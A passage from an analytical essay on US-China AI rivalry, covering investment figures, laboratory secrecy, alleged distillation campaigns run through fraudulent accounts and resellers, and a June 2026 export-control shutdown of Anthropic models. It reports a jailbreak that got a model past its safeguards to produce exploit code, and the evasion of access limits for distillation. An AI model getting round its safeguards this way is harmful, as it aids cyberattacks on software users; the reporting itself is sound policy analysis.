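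Washington's first reaction was mostly to restrict contact with China. Within two weeks, members of Congress had proposed bills to ban DeepSeek's app on government devices and to ban American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. Neither bill offered American developers any money.

The Chinese government had noticed DeepSeek before most American investors did. On the day R1 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his views on government policy at a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes him as a youthful figure among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. He must have received the invitation before anyone knew how well R1 would do.

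On 17 February DeepSeek also attended a meeting between President Xi and private companies. Xinhua's official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), reports that Xi promised to support private business in general. It was the first such meeting since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025), and technology companies had a larger share of the seats than before. The government's attitude to private technology companies, which it had restricted heavily since 2020, changed in 2025. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, also attended, having largely stayed out of public view since officials stopped a share sale by his company Ant Group in 2020. The Japanese research institute RIETI concluded from Liang's presence that China had made AI a core part of its national strategy, but AI had been part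 of that strategy since 2017.

### What the United States spends

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most. Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* puts their capital expenditure for 2025 at more than $400 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what they have spent and forecast since. Much of the remaining data comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which tracks private investment, the money that outside investors put into AI companies.

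| United States | Amount | Period and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | $285.9 billion | 2025, up 160% on 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | Over $400 billion | 2025, spent | Mint |
| The same | Over $515 billion | January to September 2026, spent | Fitzgerald |
| The same | $720–740 billion | All of 2026, forecast | Fitzgerald |
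| Stargate data centres | $100–500 billion | By 2029, announced | Stanford HAI |
| Federal AI contracts and grants | $20.4 billion | 2013 to 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Federal subsidies for chip factories | About $39 billion | Approved in 2022 | Congress |

Between July and September 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. They pay for most of this from their advertising, online shopping and cloud businesses, which produced over half a trillion dollars in cash in 2025. But they also added nearly $117 billion in debt and lease obligations that year, and Google has since begun to spend more cash than it takes in.

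Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The partners announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, but it is privately funded.

Over twelve years, the federal government committed about as much to AI contracts and grants as the four companies now spend in nine days.

### What China spends

Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, publish their capital expenditure. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent spent more between July and September 2026 than in all of 2025. In August, NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's Profit Dives 75% After Amping Up AI Spending* reported that Alibaba would spend well over its three-year budget. Most of China's public money for AI comes through state funds, state banks and state-owned companies, so the central government's budget shows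 only a small part of it.

| China | Amount | Period and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | $12.4 billion | 2025, up 32% on 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Guidance funds' investment in AI companies | About $184 billion | 2000 to 2023, estimate | Stanford HAI |
| Tencent's capital expenditure | 79 billion yuan | 2025, spent | City News Service |
| The same | 81.4 billion yuan | July to September 2026, spent | City News Service |
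| Alibaba's capital expenditure | 50.5 billion yuan | July to September 2026, spent | City News Service |
| Alibaba's AI and cloud budget | Over 380 billion yuan | Three years from 2025, planned | NDTV Profit |
| National AI investment fund | 60 billion yuan | January 2025, planned size | Company register |
| State venture capital fund for AI and other technologies | About $138 billion | March 2025, announced | Stanford HAI |
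| Bank of China's finance for the AI industry | 1 trillion yuan | Five years from 2025, announced | Bank of China |
| National network of computing centres | 43.5 billion yuan | By mid-2024, invested | National Data Administration |
| State Grid's power network | 4 trillion yuan | 2026 to 2030, planned | State Grid |

Guidance funds try to earn a return as well as serve the government's priorities. They invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, about a fifth of it in AI companies.

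The network of computing centres, which the government calls "Eastern Data, Western Computing", places data centres in inland provinces where land and electricity are cheap. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's power lines, builds for every kind of user, so only a small part of its 4 trillion yuan is for AI. But spare electricity helps data centres. The Next Web, citing the AI Index, reports that China's reserve margin, the generating capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, while decades of underinvestment have strained the American grid. China built much of this capacity before anyone planned data centres for large language models.

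### Why the totals are hard to compare

The 23-to-one ratio in private investment omits both the guidance funds and whatever large companies spend on their own laboratories. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company of 2025, had taken no venture capital when it released R1, because its parent hedge fund paid for everything, so it added nothing to China's total.

Since 2013, private investors have put $757 billion into American AI companies and $132 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of about 5.7 to one. Adding the guidance funds to China's side and federal contracts and grants to America's lowers the ratio to about 2.5 to one. This figure is rough, since the periods differ and state and private investors may have reported some of the same deals. For 2025 alone, though, public money cannot close the gap. Chinese state funds would have had to invest another $273 billion in AI companies that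 year, far more than the guidance funds invested in the previous 24 years.

Capital expenditure better reflects what each country is building. Tencent and Alibaba together spent 132 billion yuan ($19–20 billion at recent exchange rates) between July and September 2026. The four American companies spent about 11 times as much. This comparison leaves out ByteDance, which is not listed on a stock exchange. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026. If it spends that evenly over the year, including it lowers the ratio to about eight to one.

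Prices also differ between the two countries. A yuan buys roughly twice as much in China as its exchange rate suggests, but the best AI chips do not cost less there. Google expects servers to make up 60% of its spending, according to Mint. If the share is the same in China, only the other 40% buys more there. On that assumption, 100 billion yuan, worth about $14 billion, pays for what would cost about $20 billion in the United States, compared with $28 billion if chips were also half the price. Chip prices have also risen in both countries, so some of the growth in spending bought no extra computing power.

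Anyone who adds up private investment, capital expenditure and Stargate may count some dollars three times. OpenAI raises money from investors and uses much of it to rent computing power, and the owners of the data centres then report what they build as capital expenditure. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years for capacity that is part of Stargate.

Spending announcements are even less reliable than company accounts. Stargate's partners gave a range with a top figure five times the bottom one. The Chinese state venture fund is supposed to invest over 20 years, which is only about $7 billion a year, and not only in AI. Good sources also make mistakes about money already spent. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital expenditure for 2025 at more than $150 billion, but Google's parent company reported about $91 billion.

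### What the dates and the companies say

Stargate's partners announced the $500 billion project one day after R1's release, too soon for it to have been a response to the model. The technology site The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion computer called Stargate, and construction had begun at the first site, in Texas, before the end of that year. DeepSeek's V3 was already public in December 2024, but its low cost was, if anything, a reason to build less.

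Other large budgets also predated R1. Microsoft wrote on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. The four companies had already spent roughly $250 billion in 2024, according to Fitzgerald's figures. R1 may have encouraged later increases, but they continued a rise that was well under way.

The companies explain this spending to investors by citing customer demand. In April 2026 Meta's finance chief said the company had underestimated how much computing power it would need, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026). Microsoft reported that its AI business was generating revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year. By early 2026 OpenAI was generating revenue at a rate of about $25 billion a year and Anthropic at about $19 billion.

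The American tech giants also fear one another. 劉 reported in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* that they generally consider underinvesting more dangerous than overinvesting. A company that runs short of computing power loses customers to an American competitor.

Alibaba gives much the same explanation. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 that the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with orders. According to ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа*, it began to ration them, giving priority to customers who also bought its other services. A year later its revenue from AI and cloud computing had grown by 53%, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. *阿里Q3賺翻淨利躍增2.1倍…擴大AI建設 自由現金淨流出擴大*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, adds that buyers included AI laboratories, carmakers and financial companies, and that more expensive chips had raised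 Alibaba's costs. Alibaba also competes with Tencent and ByteDance for users in China.

Companies' statements to investors that demand is strong deserve more trust than the same companies' appeals to governments, because the revenue is real and investors can sue a company that misleads them about it. Executives still have an interest in telling investors that demand is strong.

A fall in the market would better test whether companies are spending for profit or for their country. Those spending for profit should cut back when they stop expecting a profit, while the others might go on with government help. Alibaba's shares have already fallen about 40% in 2026, and those of the Chinese model developers MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to roughly a tenth of their peaks. So far neither Alibaba nor Tencent has slowed its spending, although Alibaba's finance chief says the company still aims to bring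 in more cash than it spends.

### China as an argument for public support

Companies talk about China much more when they want something from the US government. In the post announcing its $80 billion in spending, Microsoft warned that China was offering developing countries subsidised AI, and asked the government to promote American exports. OpenAI said Stargate would "secure American leadership in AI".

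In October 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. The company asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. If all of a $100 billion project qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion to its owner. OpenAI's electricity figures were correct, but it would have had a financial reason to seek the credit however much capacity China had added.

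The government has granted some of these wishes. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and to offer large projects loans, grants and tax incentives. Faster permits may have mattered more than money, because a company can have the cash for a data centre and still wait years for a power connection. However, a permit that comes a year early brings a company's spending forward by a year, and increases the total only if the company would otherwise have given up or built abroad.

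Rivalry therefore explains the reasons officials gave for helping, and probably some of the speed of construction, but not why companies wanted to build. The main exception on the American side is the chip-factory subsidies of 2022, which Congress approved largely because it feared China and dependence on Taiwan.

### The comparison with Sputnik

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the American government responded with a great deal of public money:

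- The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, rose from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959.
- In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for science teaching, languages and student loans.
- NASA, which Congress created in 1958, received $5.9 billion in 1966, when it accounted for about 4.4% of federal spending.
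- Federal spending on research and development as a whole grew from about 1.3% of GDP in 1957 to nearly 1.9% in 1964.

The Cold War had already raised research budgets before 1957, so Sputnik did not cause all of this growth. But a science budget that more than triples in one year, after a public shock and a debate about it in Congress, is strong evidence of a response to a rival.

There was no similar increase in American public budgets after R1. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, while protecting much of its AI research. Congress kept most of the money but approved nothing like the increase of 1959.

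Relative to the economy, spending on the AI build-out is as large as the response to Sputnik. The four companies' forecast for 2026 equals a little over 2% of American GDP, a larger share than the federal government spent on all research in 1964, although some of it pays for warehouses and for data centres abroad. NASA had no customers and depended on funding from a Congress that wanted to beat the Soviet Union, whereas Microsoft and Google expect to sell what they build.

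### Where rivalry did change budgets

China's response to the American chip rules of 2022 resembles the response to Sputnik more closely. In May 2024 the government set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined. China's six largest state-owned banks invested in the fund for the first time, very likely under government pressure. In January 2025 the chip fund helped start the 60-billion-yuan AI fund.

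The AI fund was registered three days before R1's release, and the Bank of China announced its trillion yuan two days after Stargate, too soon for either to have been a response to those events. They fit better with the change in official thinking in early 2024, when agencies began pressing companies to work on home-grown models.

Economic trouble is another possible cause, since China's property market had slumped and the government wanted new industries to replace it.

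The conditions attached to the money help separate these motives. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Reuters reported the same week that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. A government that only wanted growth would let companies buy the best chips available. Subsidising weaker ones makes sense mainly if it expects the United States to cut off the supply, or wants to be ready in case that happens.

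The state's influence on the budgets of private Chinese companies is harder to see. Alibaba announced its 380-billion-yuan plan on 24 February 2025, a week after Xi's meeting. The timing suggests political encouragement helped, but Chinese businesses had also just seen from R1 what a domestic model could do, and Alibaba expected them to rent computing power. Rivalry has also held back some of this spending, because American chip rules limit what Alibaba can buy, as ServerNews noted.

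By late 2026, even in China, companies were spending more than the new public funds. In three months, Tencent and Alibaba spent over twice the planned size of the national AI fund. State money matters most for work that customers will not yet pay for, above all developing Chinese chips and the machines to make them.

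## What laboratories and governments stopped sharing

A laboratory short of chips and money can still learn from published methods, people who have worked elsewhere and its rivals' models. American laboratories began withholding their methods in about 2023, mainly from one another. In 2025 and 2026 the American and Chinese governments also restricted the movement of AI researchers and access to whole models, and they cited foreign rivals as a reason more explicitly than the laboratories had.

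Stated reasons for secrecy are hard to check, because a laboratory that withholds information from a local competitor also withholds it from the Chinese government and the public. Looking at who still has access to the information helps in checking those reasons.

### Published methods

In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the amount of training text and the mix of sources. In its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, the company left out the size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. It gave two reasons, the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Google, an American rival, was the company best placed to use the missing details when the report came out.

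In 2019, when OpenAI's main worry was misuse, it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false news, but it published a paper on how the model worked. With GPT-4, it sold access to the model and hid the method, as a company protecting a trade secret would. Safety can still be a reason to hide methods, since publishing them helps other laboratories build equally dangerous models.

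Google became more secretive in the same months. Its researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share its AI work only after turning it into products, according to The Washington Post. The Financial Times reported that by 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back strategically valuable papers on generative AI for six months.

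Stanford HAI concluded in the 2026 AI Index that the most capable models are now the least transparent. A related measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about training data, computing power, risks and use. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, mostly because the index dropped some of the most open developers and added four secretive ones. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from 55 to 49. The average for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fell from 49 to 41, so disclosure declined at the frontier, though the compilers also changed many of their questions.

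The four newcomers included DeepSeek, with 32 points, and Alibaba, with 26. Both let people download their model weights but scored below OpenAI's 35, partly because they disclose little about their training data.

### How distillation works

A laboratory that can't read a rival's methods can still learn from its model's answers. Distillation began as a way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and they still use it for that. The developer sends a prompt *x* to a strong model, the teacher, and records the answer as a series of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. It then adjusts the weights of a weaker model, the student, to reduce

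loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1. Over many answers, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

A company that distils its own model, training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. The student learns more from each example this way than from the finished text alone, which is usually all an outside customer sees. OpenAI has also hidden its models' full reasoning steps from users since o1, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

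DeepSeek's own R1 paper shows how well the technique can work. The company used 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 high-school mathematics contest. A model of the same size solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead gave it the trial-and-error training it had used for R1-Zero.

### The accusations and China's answer

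OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek staff had been getting round its access limits to distil its models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
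| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with those of ordinary customers.

In some requests, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a given answer, which would partly replace the steps that American companies hide. It also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. The simple programs that DeepSeek used to reward R1 work only when an answer is easy to check, but a strong model can also grade essays and advice.

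Distillation appears to have supplemented the developers' own training. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16.5 million exchanges would contain about 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly 450 times as many. The Moonshot and MiniMax totals are still large enough to matter in post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can change a model a great deal. The alleged DeepSeek total is less than a fifth of the number of examples the company used to distil R1.

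Anthropic wrote that it had linked each campaign to a developer through IP addresses, data attached to the requests and details of the computer systems involved, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The evidence is specific, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records and had an interest in the conclusion, both as the injured company and as a supporter of chip controls.

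Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because a laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects. It does need chips, but if copying lets it keep up with fewer of them, the controls achieve less unless American companies can stop the copying.

The American government took up the complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. He promised to share information about the campaigns with American companies. The FBI and two other agencies repeated the accusation in September.

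China's government rejected the April accusation as groundless. The year before, when reviewers for the journal Nature asked about R1, DeepSeek told them that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That explanation is plausible for V3, since such text is common online, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about accounts it traced to DeepSeek researchers.

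Most of the restrictions so far have come from companies. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. After the events it described in February, Anthropic tightened identity checks for universities, security researchers and start-ups, trained classifiers (small models that sort traffic) to detect distillation, and shared technical clues with other laboratories. In sharing these clues, the American companies cooperated against foreign competitors, although they would also want to stop an American start-up from copying them.

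Anthropic also gave a safety reason. A student model trained only on a teacher model's useful answers doesn't learn when to refuse, so it may help with a cyberattack when the teacher would not. The danger depends on whether the student's developer adds its own safeguards.

### Limits on people

Employees still know much of what laboratories no longer publish. In early 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, The Wall Street Journal reported. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. They could still travel, but had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities on their return.

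Beijing went further in a dispute over Manus, a company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale. The government was concerned about losing a whole company, with its staff and technology, to an American buyer.

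These limits affect scientists who might otherwise have met American colleagues at a conference, so they may also reduce the number of joint papers. They hinder foreign access but do little about domestic competition, because Chinese laboratories can still hire one another's staff.

The American government has mostly relied on criminal law and security requirements. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had founded a start-up in China while still working for Google, so the case involved commercial gain as well as a foreign state. A defence law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI companies that supply it, including protection against theft by insiders.

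Laboratories have also restricted their own employees' access to information. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which staff could see or discuss sensitive projects, installed fingerprint scanners and kept some technology on computers with no internet connection. OpenAI had sped up these measures after DeepSeek released R1. The precautions also protect it from American rivals, which were then offering its researchers very high salaries.

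### The order of 2 June 2026

Until 2026 the US government had no procedure for deciding who could use a finished American model. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped, would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The administration then began work on an executive order.

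Trump signed the order, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. He gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' abilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic spying, would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then volunteer to:

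- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose which partners would get early access.

Trump mentioned theft by "adversaries" but did not name China. He also wrote that the section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

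On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, in any country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

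American law has treated nuclear weapons data as secret since 1946, but no similar law covers AI models, so Lutnick used export controls. He sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. He cited a rule on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an export control expert who said the department had never used that power.

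### Whether China was the reason

In giving the official grounds for the restrictions, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not explain what those users would do with them. Bloomberg, in an account published by The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

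Officials who spoke anonymously put more emphasis on the company's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5. Another official called them a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. These accounts could all be true, because officials may have approved the model and changed their minds when they learned of the jailbreak.

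Some evidence suggests a specific concern about China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group would distil the model. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. The breadth of the order doesn't rule out this motive. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, but the resellers it described in February could reach Claude through accounts that appeared to belong to people in other countries.

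There is better evidence that the jailbreak triggered the withdrawal of Fable 5. But if officials were worried only about what the jailbreak revealed, withdrawing the model kept little from China. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

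The government's dispute with Anthropic may also have played a part. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But in late June officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, which suggests that their worry about cyber abilities was not limited to Anthropic. They probably feared misuse by many kinds of attacker, and the rule about foreign military intelligence let them act within hours.

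### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order depended on an unusual reading of the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Fable 5's users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or the code.

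The rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program to its source code. This weakens one reply the department could make, that access to a model amounts to release because a rival with enough of its answers can copy some of its abilities through distillation. The government's case is stronger for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, which are the technology itself.

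Eleven days after the order, a legal technology company sued the government over it. House members had also written to the department to ask about the factual basis for the order and whether officials had followed the required process of consultation and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

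### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that Anthropic had made significant progress with the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that he also exempted those organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

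In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. None of the published conditions was specific to China.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. This improved safety, though probably only slightly. In the meantime, people defending computer networks, including those in allied countries, could not use the model for 19 days. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the literal wording of the order shut out the institute's foreign staff as well. The public does not know which model the next such order will cover, or what evidence it will be based on.

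### GPT-5.6 and approval in practice

The day before Mythos 5 partly returned, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, on security grounds. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies access on 26 June. OpenAI identified the companies to the government.

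OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making this kind of access process the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company said it had agreed to the process because it was the quickest way to a general release. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the June order said. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's main product. Two cases are little evidence of a system, but in both a company waited for officials before serving the public, and a developer planning its next release would be unwise to ignore that.

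The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether developers may share models with other governments. The last question matters for safety because allied testing centres can't examine models that developers aren't allowed to share with them.

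This secrecy is aimed at the public more than at China or competing companies. The developers know at least what officials have asked of them. Keeping a test of cyber abilities classified makes some sense, since the details could help attackers or let developers train for the test. Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners seems much less likely to help an enemy. While those rules are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials favour some companies over others.

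### Why Chinese developers give their weights away

While American companies and officials were deciding who could use Fable 5, many Chinese developers still let anyone download their models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues link this practice to the American chip controls in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). They argue that a country unsure of its access to foreign chips and models will put more value on models that anyone can run, alter and improve without permission.

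To test this, they counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to work on it. They looked at the weeks around four American decisions: the chip-subsidy law of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Projects related to large language models gained an average of 0.143 forks a week among developers they classed as Chinese and 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. They also compared these projects with unrelated ones to account for any general rise in Chinese programming.

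A serious weakness of the study is that it inferred each developer's location from the hour of the fork. It counted forks up to the 17:00 hour as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time. If the study does too, its Chinese group includes the whole working day in Berlin and the morning in New York. The larger group would also show a larger rise in absolute numbers even if interest grew at the same rate everywhere. That alone is unlikely to produce a twelvefold difference, but it makes the size of the effect unreliable.

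Some of the forks after the December 2024 controls may also reflect excitement about V3, a new model that DeepSeek released less than four weeks later. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association, which is all the evidence supports.

Chinese policy also favoured openness before the American controls began. The State Council encouraged open innovation in 2015, and the five-year plan of 2021 supported open-source communities. The controls may have strengthened this policy.

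Developers also have commercial reasons to release weights. A company with few chips can't serve many customers itself, but people who download its model run it on their own machines. Releasing weights also brings a little-known laboratory attention and recruits, and reassures foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that his company's advantage was its team.

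The June withdrawal gave foreign customers another reason to prefer open weights, since no government can switch off a model they have already downloaded. This is also the main safety drawback of open weights. Anthropic could block a jailbreak within weeks because every request to Fable 5 passed through its own systems, whereas Moonshot can't repair copies of Kimi on other people's computers.

Americans also use the Chinese models, though perhaps without disclosing it. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention these models in papers, but that American patents rarely do. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers prefer to leave out Chinese names. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, and the best-known Chinese models date from late 2024 or later.

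### Whether China is becoming less open

The Chinese government still strongly supported open weights in 2026. Xi Jinping called for "open-source development and openness" at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Moonshot and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had both become more open.

The clearest retreat from sharing has been among companies. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in the Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, but in September 2025 it withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max. ByteDance also offers its best models only as a service. Both companies have large cloud businesses and can earn money by running models for customers, which a small laboratory short of chips cannot easily do.

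The United States, meanwhile, has moved slightly toward openness. The White House encouraged open weights in its July 2025 plan, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, though neither was its best. In 2026 Nvidia and other companies argued that American leadership depends partly on open models that developers everywhere build on, and the Department of Energy started a programme to support such models for science. In both countries, companies that sell access to their strongest models now tend to keep the weights of those models private and give away weaker models.

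## Two proposals modelled on nuclear history

Americans who expect AI to upset the balance of power have drawn opposite lessons from the history of the atomic bomb. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI before China. Four months later, three prominent Americans warned that rivals would sabotage such a programme, and argued that the threat of sabotage could stop either country from using AI to dominate the other. The American government has adopted neither proposal. Nuclear history gives little support to the first and mixed support to the second. It also shows that enemies can share safety technology while they compete.

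### A Manhattan Project for AI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations from the commission's 12 members, and the top one is for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every mental domain and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half describes human-level AI and the second half describes something close to superintelligence, so it is unclear when the programme would have finished.

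The commissioners wanted Congress to let agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders. A chipmaker short of chips would have to fill a DX order before any other. The army owned the factories of the original Manhattan Project, although companies ran many of them. The commissioners would have left ownership with the companies, so their proposal looks more like a very large defence contract than the Manhattan Project.

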